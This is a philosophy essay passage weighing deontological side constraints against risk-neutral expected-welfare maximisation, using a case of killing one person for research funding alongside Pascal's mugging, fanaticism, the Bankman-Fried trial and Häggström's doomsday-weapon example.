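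Chappell thinks the quiet view makes morality lamentable, because we would have to wish that other people did wrong. A quiet deontologist who converts others to deontology resembles an egoist who encourages other people to be selfish. But he argues that the robust view is inconsistent with caring properly about the five. The argument compares four outcomes, the first two of which appear in his earlier post *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Applied to the assassins, they are:

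- *Five Killings*: Anna refuses, and the assassins kill their victims.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: Anna kills Ruth, and the assassins go home.
- *Failed Prevention*: Anna kills Ruth, and the assassins kill their victims anyway.
- *Six Killings*: six people die in six ordinary murders.

A robust deontologist prefers Five Killings, in which five people are murdered, to One Killing to Prevent Five, in which Anna kills Ruth to save them, or at least allows a bystander to have that preference. But once Anna has killed Ruth, it matters enormously whether the five survive, so One Killing to Prevent Five must be better than Failed Prevention, in which the five die anyway, by more than the badness of a single murder. Failed Prevention seems no worse than Six Killings. It follows that Five Killings is better than Six Killings by more than the badness of a single murder, which is a contradiction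 because the two cases differ by exactly one murder.

The robust deontologist could deny that Failed Prevention is as good as Six Killings, but then a murder committed to save five people would have to be much worse than one committed out of spite. She could deny that these preferences must be transitive, but then she would face the cyclic preferences that trouble partial aggregationists. Neither option is attractive, and I expect most people who find the argument forceful to fall back on the quiet view.

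The quiet view may be easier to accept than Chappell suggests. If a father can save either his own daughter or two other children, many of us think he should save his daughter. A stranger on the beach may reasonably hope that he saves the two, but we don't conclude from this that parents have no special duties. A commenter on the post added that quiet deontologists can consistently argue against consequentialism in public, because violating rights so rarely does good in practice. Chappell largely agreed, but thought that anyone who reasons this way should be happier than most deontologists are with a consequentialism that keeps ordinary rules for practical reasons.

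### One life for a million

In Revised Transplant, the surgeon can save a million people by killing one. MacAskill and colleagues use the case to divide deontologists into two camps. Absolutists think she still must not do it. Moderates, or threshold deontologists, think a million lives are enough to justify it. Rawling also describes threshold deontologists in *Deontology*.

Absolutism is hard to believe when the numbers are large enough. If the surgeon must refuse to kill one person to save a million, she must also refuse to kill one to save a billion, which MacAskill and colleagues find even more counterintuitive than utilitarianism. Some philosophers soften the view by supposing, as Williams did, that morality doesn't apply to certain catastrophes. Portmore explains that an act can then be neither permissible nor impermissible, just as a table is neither. On this view, the absolutist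 doesn't have to condemn the surgeon for killing one person to save a million, but can't advise her on whether to do it.

MacAskill and colleagues object to threshold deontology on two grounds. First, they find it incoherent, since the surgeon sacrifices an innocent person for the greater good in both versions of Transplant, and whatever forbids one killing should forbid the other. This objection isn't very strong, because a reason can be powerful without being unlimited. My promise to help a friend move house should keep me from going to a party I'd enjoy more, but not from saving someone's leg. The second objection, based on Nozick's remark about tools, is more serious. A person whom others may kill for a large enough benefit is a little like the saw that may be used only under certain conditions. Portmore can reply that she is still far better protected than she would be under utilitarianism,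 and that a person becomes more inviolable if others may kill her only to save 1,000 people rather than 999.

They also object that any particular threshold is arbitrary, asking why the killing should become permissible at a million lives and not at 900,000. Threshold deontologists often reply that vague boundaries are common in morality. Portmore gives the example of someone who makes a promise while drunk. She can certainly make a binding promise when sober and certainly can't when her blood alcohol is near a lethal level, but no exact level marks the change. Nobody infers from this that drunk people can always make binding promises, or that sober people never can.

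This explains why nobody can give an exact number, but not why the vague region lies near 1,000 lives instead of near 100 or 10 million. By contrast, we know roughly why a few drinks don't matter and a bottle of whisky does. A utilitarian can explain why the killing breaks even at one life saved, if each life counts equally. A threshold deontologist has to rely on judgements about cases, and the experiments by Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people's judgements vary a good deal.

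A threshold also has a strange effect at its boundary. Suppose it is exactly 1,000 and the treatment would save 999 people, so Anna must not kill Ruth. If one more person catches the disease, Anna may kill her, and that person seems to count for more than any of the other 999. Part of the answer is that every weighing has a point at which a small addition tips the balance, as a single vote can decide an election.

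Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on where the threshold is. He argues that if it is wrong to harm one person for a somewhat greater benefit to another, two acts can each be wrong although doing both is permissible. Suppose two prisoners are in pain. One dial adds 1 unit of pain to the first prisoner and takes 2 away from the second, and another dial does the reverse. Turning either dial harms one prisoner to help the other, but turning both leaves each prisoner with 1 unit less pain. A deontologist can say that the two turns are one act, which harms nobody, but she then needs a rule for which movements make up one act.

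For the funding case, the size of the threshold matters more than its sharpness. If it is 1,000 lives, a threshold deontologist must allow the killing in Sure, which saves ten times as many. She can forbid it by setting the threshold at a million, but the rich man may have enough money to meet that threshold too. If saving a life costs 5,000 dollars, he needs 5 million dollars to make a killing permissible at the lower threshold and 5 billion at the higher one. A threshold deontologist who finds this intolerable could hold that constraints give way to avert a disaster but never in return for a payment. She would then have to explain why the source of the rescue should make so much difference to what happens to the 10,000 people who need it.

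### Risking a killing

Absolutists avoid these questions about numbers but face similar ones about probability. Almost everything we do has some chance of killing somebody. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a medical procedure that has a tiny chance of killing the patient but will certainly save millions of others. An absolutist who forbids any risk of killing must forbid both this procedure and everyday activities such as driving to work.

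*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) examines several ways of making absolutism workable. If we treat a killing as infinitely bad, any act with the slightest chance of causing one has an infinitely bad expected value, so driving carefully ranks no better than murder. If we instead put avoiding killings first and use all other benefits only to break ties, we must always choose the act with the smallest risk of killing, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan remarked would require us to "stay huddled in the corner".

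The natural solution for absolutists is to ignore any chance of killing below some cut-off, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and later Huemer, argued that absolutists cannot deal satisfactorily with risk. One difficulty is that small risks add up. Suppose the cut-off is 1 per cent, and each of two acts has a 0.8 per cent chance of killing a different innocent person. Each act is below the cut-off, but someone who does both has about a 1.6 per cent chance of killing at least one person, which is above it. So she may do either act, and perhaps one after the other, but the two acts judged together are forbidden.

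An absolutist can reply that the constraint protects each person separately, so only risks to the same person should be added together. Neither person here faces more than a 0.8 per cent chance. But on this view a factory could release fumes that gave each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. No individual's risk would come near the limit, although the fumes would kill about ten people.

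Barrington found another problem with ignoring unlikely outcomes. The verdict can depend on how we divide the outcomes up. Boris and Doris are military commanders who must not kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. If they went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building containing 100 people, and Doris's would hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 people, with a 0.2 per cent chance of each. If we ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3 per cent, Boris must count his single outcome and cancel the test. Doris can ignore both of hers and go ahead, though her test is just as dangerous. Dividing the outcomes more finely would let her ignore as large a risk as she liked.

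We can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the total chance that an act kills someone, which is 0.4 per cent for both commanders. Under *Filtered Maximization*, Barrington's own development of this idea, we first reject every act whose expected number of killings is too high, however much good it would do. We then choose the best of the remaining acts by ordinary expected value, still counting any risk of killing as a cost. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, we may drive a car that has a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, but not one that has the same chance of setting off a nuclear war that would kill 8 billion, because the expected number of killings would be 8,000. This deals with Boris and Doris, but a hundred ordinary trips still add up to the limit, so a supporter must decide whether to apply it to each trip or to a lifetime of driving.

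Under any of these cut-offs, an absolutist forbids killing Ruth in every version, because Anna is certain to kill her. The uncertainty in Likely and Remote concerns the benefit, which matters only to a threshold deontologist. Portmore gives an example of a rule for uncertain killings, under which someone may take a chance *n* of murdering a person only to save at least *n* × 1,000 lives. This rule would forbid spinning a wheel that was certain to save 499 people but had a 50 per cent chance of killing an innocent bystander, because 50 per cent of 1,000 is 500. Since Anna is certain to kill Ruth, the rule would permit the killing only to save at least 1,000 people, but we still need to know how to count people she will only probably save, or probably not save.

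| Version | Expected lives saved | Most probable number saved | Does the expected number reach 1,000? | Does the most probable number reach 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Likely | 10,000 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Remote | 10,000 | 0 | Yes | No |

A threshold of 1,000 permits all three killings if it applies to the expected number of lives saved, but only the killing in Sure if it applies to the most probable number. Using the most probable number fits the thought that a killing needs something definite to justify it, but it goes wrong when many people act. Suppose 500 rich men make offers like the one in Likely, each for research on a different disease. Each killing will probably achieve nothing, so the rule forbids every one. Yet the chance that all 500 together produce at least one treatment is over 99 per cent, and the most probable number is five, which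 would save 10,000 people for every victim. Grouping doesn't affect Remote in the same way. Even killing all 8 billion people now alive would give less than a 1 per cent chance of success, and nobody would be left to benefit.

### When the stakes are astronomical

Chappell argues in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* that, on moderate deontology, high enough stakes override even the most serious side constraints. If he is right, Ruth cannot escape the demand in Remote by appealing to constraints, since $10^{16}$ lives are at stake. He is defending Greaves and MacAskill's principle that when the stakes are very high, we should choose a near-best option, provided that doing so violates no serious side constraint and the personal cost is fairly small. That proviso would exempt Anna, but Chappell argues that moderate deontologists already accept a stronger principle.

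Absolutists reject this entirely, and moderates don't have to accept it in the form that threatens Ruth. A threshold deontologist believes that enough good can justify a killing, but she can require that the killing will probably bring that good about. She has to treat a one in a trillion chance of saving $10^{16}$ lives as equivalent to saving 10,000 people only if she is risk-neutral, and believing in thresholds doesn't commit her to that. She does have to address the 500 killings, but they count against forbidding the killing in Likely, not in Remote.

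A deontologist can also question whose good counts. Mogensen argues in *Staking our future* that we should reject the Stakes Principle, on which enough good always outweighs a right. His argument draws on Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people will ever exist. He describes a plausible view on which improving the far future may be the best thing we could do, but we have no general obligation to do it, however much value is at stake. The deontologist might similarly hold that people who will never exist unless Anna kills Ruth have no claim on Anna to bring them into existence. Only people now alive would then count towards the threshold, and the money in Remote saves far less than one of them on average.

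### The Paralysis Argument

Defenders of maximisation can also construct extreme cases against deontology. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that a constraint against causing harm forbids nearly everything we do.

The argument begins with a trip to buy milk. By joining the traffic, you delay other drivers by a fraction of a second, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A tiny delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so different people will be born, and they will drive cars and have children of their own. American motorists have on average three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Over the centuries, your trip will lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent about as many.

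A trip to buy milk could indirectly cause some deaths and prevent others. A consequentialist can let these effects cancel out, since you have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues. But deontologists usually think that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for helping them. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to shaking a box of magic dice. A low roll will save a life, a high roll will kill someone, and you get a dollar either way. If killing someone is twice as bad as saving someone is good, an even chance of each is as bad in expectation as losing half a life, and a dollar doesn't make up for that. You therefore shouldn't shake the box, and by the same reasoning it seems you shouldn't go out to buy milk.

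If you stay at home and sit still, other people will be born and some will die in crashes, but you will only have *allowed* those deaths. It therefore seems that you should do as little as possible. By this reasoning, saving a drowning child would be worse than buying milk, since everything the child and her descendants ever did would follow from your act. MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as absurd and use it against the principles that lead to it, just as critics of utilitarianism use the case of Ruth.

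One reply is that effects nobody could foresee are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" can't mean "certain", because that would permit recklessness. It can't mean "above some fixed probability" either, because the size of the harm matters too. Suppose the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just small enough to ignore. You should reconsider pressing it if you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people.

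Perhaps you aren't responsible for the harm, because other people's choices intervene. A drunk driver who kills someone in 2150 is responsible for the death, even if he exists because you once bought milk. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that we can do harm through other people, since it is wrong to sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians, even if he could buy them elsewhere. But the arms dealer foresees the murders, so it seems reasonable to hold him responsible for them without holding you responsible for an unknown driver's drunkenness a century from now.

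Even sitting still might count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly why, so they aren't fully confident that the argument recommends immobility. But they doubt that the alternative would be much better, since it might require us to live with as little planning and intention as possible.

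The most promising reply for Ruth's defenders is that buying milk makes nobody's prospects worse. For any particular person, now or in the future, your trip is as likely to prevent a fatal accident as to cause one. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an ambulance whose on-board AI stops it from braking for a pedestrian when running her over would save more people in the ambulance. Buying it may make everyone in town safer, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town would be wrong to do so. Someone who accepts the reply must disagree with them about the ambulance, and should probably also topple the suitcase in Caspar Hare's case, because that improves everyone's chances too. But she can still defend Ruth, because Anna's plan makes Ruth's prospects much worse.

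MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. The immediate benefit of buying milk is small compared with the act's enormous effects in the distant future, but some acts aim to improve that future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The expected benefits of such an act may be large enough to outweigh the unforeseen harm it will do. A deontologist can therefore avoid paralysis by devoting her life to improving the long-term future. This is extremely demanding, so she could no longer object that consequentialism asks too much of people.

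It would also weaken her case for refusing the rich man's offer in Remote. If the expected benefits to future people can justify acts that will lead to many deaths, she has to explain why they can't justify one more death. She could say that those deaths are side effects with no identifiable victims, whereas Anna would be killing Ruth to get the money.

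## Gambles with enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Killing Ruth in Remote is both a murder and a gamble that will almost certainly fail, so someone who refuses may be objecting to the murder or to the gamble. Critics of risk neutrality can test it on its own with gambles that involve no murder.

### Double or nothing

In one thought experiment, a button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything good in the world, by creating a second Earth far away, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the world is worth 1, pressing the button has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a total expected-welfare maximiser ought to press it. If she wins, there are two Earths, and pressing again would leave four or none. The expected value of pressing is again 2 per cent higher than that of stopping. This holds however often she has won, so she ought to keep pressing.

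| Rounds played | Expected value | Chance that anything is left | Earths if anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in $10^{30}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

After 100 rounds the expected value has risen sevenfold, but all of it comes from an outcome that has almost no chance of happening. If the number of rounds is unlimited, someone who always presses is certain to destroy the world eventually.

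The gamble resembles the older *St Petersburg paradox*. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 dollar to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected payout is infinite. Yet few people would pay even 50 dollars to play.

Pressing the button may kill 8 billion people who haven't agreed to the risk, and the reward consists of people who would not otherwise exist, so the case still isn't a clean test of risk neutrality. To remove both features, suppose asteroids are about to hit two inhabited planets, each as populous and happy as ours. One defence plan will certainly save one planet. The other has a 51 per cent chance of saving both and a 49 per cent chance of saving neither. The numbers are the same as before, and the maximiser must choose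 the riskier plan. Many people would rather be sure of saving one planet, and a side constraint against killing can't explain their preference.

### Bankman-Fried's answer

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about the button. Bankman-Fried was then a billionaire who said he was making money to give it away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen first asked whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described the game and asked whether he would keep playing.

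Bankman-Fried said the two Earths must not interact, since humanity might have settled the second one anyway, in which case doubling the planets would not double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real, but he set both points aside and treated the case as a pure hypothetical. He never said outright that he would play. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, however, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." When Cowen asked which implications of his utilitarianism he could not accept, he named none and said only that expected values become very hard to think about once infinite happiness is possible.

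His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed ten months later. At his trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, described a similar gamble. She said he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). With a fair coin, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the present world, so a risk-neutral person should be indifferent. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan instead spoke of odds "imperceptibly greater" than even, according to Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. Any such edge would oblige a maximiser to flip the coin. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, printed the judge's remark above his earlier conversation with Bankman-Fried.

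Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX was right under total expected-welfare maximisation only if it had the highest expected welfare on the evidence he had. That calculation has to include the customers' losses, the chance of being caught, and the damage to the causes he funded. The fraud is therefore not necessarily a real-life reductio, in which someone followed the theory and did something terrible. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had held him up as an example, withdrew its endorsement within days of FTX's collapse.

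It also isn't clear that the theory motivated Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2024) reported that Kaplan rejected the defence's claim of altruistic motives and said that Bankman-Fried wanted political influence. According to Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried knew the fraud was wrong but regretted it as a bad bet on not getting caught. That description fits a selfish gambler as well as a utilitarian one.

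The case does illustrate a practical danger. Bankman-Fried's lawyer told the court that his client made decisions "with math in his head", not malice in his heart. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports the prosecutor's answer that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again whenever he thought the mathematics justified it. A risk-neutral gambler has little room for error. If the button's true chance of success is 49.9 per cent instead of 51, pressing it is worth slightly less than stopping, and if it fails, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Many decision-makers can't estimate a probability to within one percentage point.

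### Pascal's mugging

A gambler with a 51 per cent chance has reasonable odds of winning one round, but other cases use probabilities so small that winning is practically impossible. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to create $10^{30}$ long and happy lives in return. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you give his story even a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of being true, the expected gain from handing over the wallet is $10^{10}$ lives. If you are more sceptical, he can promise more lives. Yudkowsky, who posed the choice between torture and dust specks, named this *Pascal's mugging*, after Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward justifies religious belief whatever sacrifices it requires.

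The rich man in the funding case could save 50 million dollars by telling Anna that he is a wizard and that $10^{30}$ people will live if she kills Ruth.

The natural reply is that the wizard's claim becomes less credible as the number grows. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, he gains nothing by promising more. This handles ordinary liars well, but it has an odd result when the numbers are huge. To resist an offer of 3^^^3 lives, Anna would have to give it a probability of around 1 in 3^^^3. No evidence she could gather would then convince her, even if the wizard parted the sea. She could also reason that a wizard who wants Ruth dead might just as well be planning to torment $10^{30}$ people once she is, so that the two possibilities cancel out. But they have to cancel exactly, because if his promise makes the good outcome more likely than the bad one by even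 1 part in $10^{20}$, killing Ruth has the higher expected welfare.

### Fanaticism

The mugger exploits the theory's *fanaticism*, its preference for a tiny chance of a large enough good over any certain modest good. Total expected-welfare maximisation is fanatical because it is risk-neutral and puts no limit on how much welfare an outcome can contain. For any certain good *g* and any probability *p* above zero, a chance *p* of a good larger than *g*/*p* has a higher expected value than *g*.

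*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes a choice between a hundred years of life full of everything that makes a life good and a gamble. The gamble has a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of giving you an even better life and otherwise kills you at once. Most of us would take the hundred years, however good the better life was. Most of us would also prefer a guarantee of hundreds of millions of happy years for everyone on Earth to a gamble with the same odds on a still better future. A fanatic must take both gambles if the prizes are large enough.

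These gambles put a good future at risk. MacAskill describes a worse kind in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks there are fairly strong arguments for ranking outcomes by total welfare, but finds one implication, which he calls *Extreme Fanaticism*, very hard to believe. Under Extreme Fanaticism, you ought to give up a wonderful outcome you could have for certain in exchange for a chance of a prize, with a dreadful outcome otherwise, if the prize is good enough. This holds however wonderful and dreadful the two outcomes are, and for any chance above zero.

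In his example, the choice is between a certain billion galaxies of bliss and a gamble. The gamble has a 99.99999 per cent chance of producing a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering and a 0.00001 per cent chance of producing something sufficiently good. If a galaxy of bliss is worth 1 and a galaxy of suffering −1, the certain outcome is worth $10^9$, and the chance of suffering contributes about $-10^{18}$ to the gamble's expected value. The gamble therefore has the higher expected value if the good outcome is worth more than about $10^{25}$.

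Astronomers have found far fewer galaxies than that, but the same reasoning works on a smaller scale. Suppose all 8 billion people now alive could have excellent lives, worth 1 each. Instead, we could accept a near certainty that they all live in torment, at −1 each, in exchange for a 1 in 10 million chance of a vast future population with excellent lives. The gamble has the higher expected total if that population exceeds about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$. Bostrom estimates $10^{34}$ years of life for a humanity that spreads through space, which is far above this threshold.

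Tarsney's definition of fanaticism lets the outcome of losing be as bad as we like, so anyone who accepts fanaticism in that form has already accepted MacAskill's Extreme Fanaticism.

### The lunatic in Germany

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about the dangers of science and technology, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagined how a politician might apply this reasoning. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to wipe out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who has taken Bostrom's argument to heart might conclude that he should launch a full-scale nuclear attack and kill everyone in Germany.

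Germany had about 82 million inhabitants when the book came out. If we count only people now alive, the attack saves about 8,000 lives on average and kills 82 million people, so it is absurd by the theory's own standard. If we also count Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future people, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth $10^{10}$ lives, and the attack saves about 120 lives for each one it takes. It breaks even at $8.2 \times 10^{13}$ future lives. The president's arithmetic is correct, provided that future people count fully and the attack has no other effect on humanity's survival.

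Häggström points out that annihilating Germany would damage international stability and would probably raise the risk of a global nuclear war that ends humanity by more than one in a million. An increase of more than about 0.99 in a million would make attacking worse in expected welfare than not attacking. This reply is much stronger here than in Remote, where we could only guess whether a murder would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Destroying a NATO member with nuclear weapons is an obvious way to start a larger war. A sensible president would also contact the German police before considering an attack.

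Häggström was not reassured, because he doubted that world leaders would understand such points. He says he is inclined to accept Bostrom's conclusion in the abstract but is extremely uneasy about politicians taking it literally. His own answer is a side constraint that there are "things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. Bergström (2016), reviewing the book, reads him as drawn towards spending nearly everything we can on humanity's survival, but resisting that conclusion too.

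Critics later used the case to argue against *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The best known of them is the philosopher Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres. Torres reported that Häggström rejects the attack but argued that others might accept it, on the grounds that the loss of Germany would hardly matter from the viewpoint of humanity as a whole as long as the species survived.

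Häggström objected to this use of his work in *Phil Torres' article*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he complains that Torres repeatedly gives the misleading impression that Häggström opposes longtermism. Another participant says Häggström meant the case as an example of how not to be a longtermist. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that Torres treats sentences from academic philosophy as policy advice and drops qualifications. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be our first, second, third and fourth priority, but omits the opening words "For standard utilitarians".

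These complaints are a fair defence of Häggström and Bostrom, but not of total expected-welfare maximisation. Even if destroying Germany carried no risk of a wider war, a longtermist who accepts side constraints could refuse to do it, whereas someone who only maximises could not. One participant in the forum discussion agreed that Torres misrepresents things but still worried about how longtermists present their case. An early version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper had said that we can often ignore an act's effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill had already removed this sentence, but the participant feared that one like it might someday help persuade somebody that an atrocity was justified, especially since the probabilities are so subjective.

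### Ignoring small probabilities

Perhaps we should treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. Tarsney cites the philosopher Bradley Monton as a defender of this rule, known as *Nicolausian discounting* after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. If the cut-off is a probability of 1 in 100,000, you keep your wallet, the president ignores the lunatic and Anna turns down the offer in Remote.

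The rule leads to bad decisions when there are many small risks. Suppose a million lunatics in different places, each working alone, each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and the president can have each of them arrested for a dollar. Each risk falls below the cut-off, so if he considers them one at a time, he won't arrest anyone, even though the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Cut-offs for risky killings have the same problem, but here ignoring small risks could let everyone die.

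Double or nothing shows a related inconsistency. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million. Someone deciding in advance whether to play 21 rounds will refuse, because the chance of surviving them all is below the cut-off and she ignores it. If she decides one round at a time, she will accept each round, because her chance of surviving it is 51 per cent. She will also agree in advance to 20 rounds, since the chance of surviving those is about 1 in 700,000, which is above the cut-off. So even when she plans ahead, the rule lets her accept a gamble that will almost certainly destroy the world.

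Tarsney's more basic objection is that most real choices involve small *differences* in probability, not small probabilities. When you vote, for example, your candidate may already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, which your vote raises very slightly. Suppose that other dangers already give humanity a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that the lunatic raises it to about 10.0001 per cent. Extinction is then far too likely to ignore, with or without the attack on Germany, so the rule doesn't change the president's original calculation. The same is true of Remote if the catastrophe is a real danger whatever Anna does.

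She could ignore small differences as well as small probabilities. Tarsney thinks we should care about how things turn out, not about the difference we make. Someone who always ignores small differences also faces a version of the button in reverse. Suppose she would rather have a sure extra hour of happiness than move 1 per cent of probability from ruin to utopia, however much better utopia is than ruin. She starts out certain of utopia, and we offer her a sure extra hour in exchange for moving 1 per cent of probability from utopia to ruin. Given her preferences, she should accept this offer and each later one like it. After a hundred trades she has a hundred extra hours and is certain of ruin, an outcome she considers much worse than the one she started with.

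Tarsney proves a general result of this kind. Anyone who always refuses to trade a sure gain for small shifts in probability must give up at least one of three principles: a ban on circular preferences, a weak rule in favour of prospects that are sure to turn out better, and the claim that any outcome could have been better or worse. The result also counts against a refinement called *tail discounting*, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a thin slice of probability at each end. Petra Kosonen and others had already noticed that this rule can be fanatical, because it ignores neither the great prize nor the disaster when both have middling probabilities.

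Tarsney suggests that we need not be fanatics, because a rational person may have gaps in her preferences, so that she regards neither option as better without regarding them as equally good. On that view, rationality requires Anna neither to prefer killing Ruth in Remote nor to prefer sparing her, so a critic who thinks the killing is forbidden still needs another reason.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

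*Risk-averse* decision rules take every probability into account but give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. This differs from the caution of the health official, who valued each extra unit of welfare less than the one before. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who values every unit of a good equally. Most people would still think it reasonable for her to prefer 30 units for certain to a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing, even though the toss is worth 50 on average.

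One rule that permits this starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The coin toss then scores 0.5² × 100 = 25, less than 30. Double or nothing scores 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52, so under this rule we should not press the button.

But it makes Häggström's case worse, because there the disaster is the improbable outcome. Squaring the 999,999 in a million chance of survival roughly doubles the weight of the lunatic's threat. If extinction is the worst that can happen, the margin in favour of attacking Germany is now about 240 to 1 instead of 120 to 1.

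Extinction may not be the worst that can happen. Pettigrew considers four futures and measures them in years of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | $10^{11}$ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^4$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

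A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity and raises the probability of extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Under risk neutrality, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion.

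Under the squaring rule, the 1 in 100,000 chance of the happy future counts as only 1 in 10 billion and adds $10^9$ units. The miserable future counts at about double its probability and subtracts $2 \times 10^{12}$. The mediocre future adds only about $10^{11}$, so the threat of misery outweighs the other two futures, and the rule favours a donation that makes any long future less likely. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation is about 18 million units better than doing nothing, and giving to the Happy Future Fund is about 18 million worse. A milder rule, which raises chances to the power of 1.5, gives the same ranking, although someone who followed it would still take the coin toss for 100 over a certain 30.

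A risk-averse president who accepted these figures would spare Germany, but only because he would be content to let the lunatic succeed. The squaring rule doesn't protect Ruth either. If she has 40 good years left, her death is a loss of at most 40 units, and the rule would favour killing her to make human extinction more likely by as little as 1 in 45 billion.

The result depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If that future were less than about a tenth as likely as Pettigrew assumes, the squaring rule would favour the Happy Future Fund again. A risk-averse donor would also prefer a third charity to either of these if it made the miserable future less likely by the same amount as the Quiet End Foundation, but made the mediocre future more likely instead of extinction. Critics can therefore say that Pettigrew's conclusion holds only when nobody can reduce misery except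 by preventing people from existing.

Pettigrew also gives two possible accounts of why attitudes to risk should affect what is morally right. On the first, each of us should apply our own attitude to risk to moral as well as private choices, so a cautious person and a bold one may have different duties. On the second, we should use an attitude that reflects the attitudes of everyone the choice will affect, perhaps with extra weight for the cautious. Since most populations are risk-averse, even a bold donor would then have to choose cautiously. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reductio of the longtermist's account of value or of consequentialism, but he takes no side.

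## Putting a ceiling on total value

We can resist the mugger without adjusting the probabilities by limiting how much value his offer can have. Value is *bounded* if adding welfare moves it towards a ceiling that it never passes. Once the mugger has promised enough lives, promising more then adds almost nothing to the value of his offer.

The ceiling could apply to a single life or to the whole world. Perhaps no one life, however long and blissful, can add more than a certain amount to the world's value. That would deal with Nozick's utility monster, whose gains would soon stop justifying our sacrifices. But it wouldn't help Ruth in Remote, where the prize is $10^{16}$ people with ordinary lives. Protecting her requires a limit on the value of the whole world. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, builds his main example from many separate lives so that limiting the value of each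 life doesn't avoid the problem.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that we could either put the limit on goodness itself, or say that goodness has no limit but that we ought to maximise the expectation of something that levels off as goodness grows. The arithmetic can be the same either way, though some objections work better against one version than the other.

### The funding case with a ceiling

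Let *W* be the number of lives saved, and let *K* be a number that fixes how quickly value levels off. A simple curve with a ceiling of 1 is

$$v(W) = 1 - e^{-W/K}$$

Suppose *K* is $10^{10}$, or 10 billion lives. Saving 10 billion people then scores 0.63 and saving 100 billion scores 0.99995. For much smaller numbers, the curve is almost a straight line and each life adds about $10^{-10}$, so killing Ruth lowers the score by about $10^{-10}$.

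| Version | Score if it succeeds | Probability of success | Expected gain | Cost of killing Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Likely | $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 100 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Remote | almost 1 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-10}$ |

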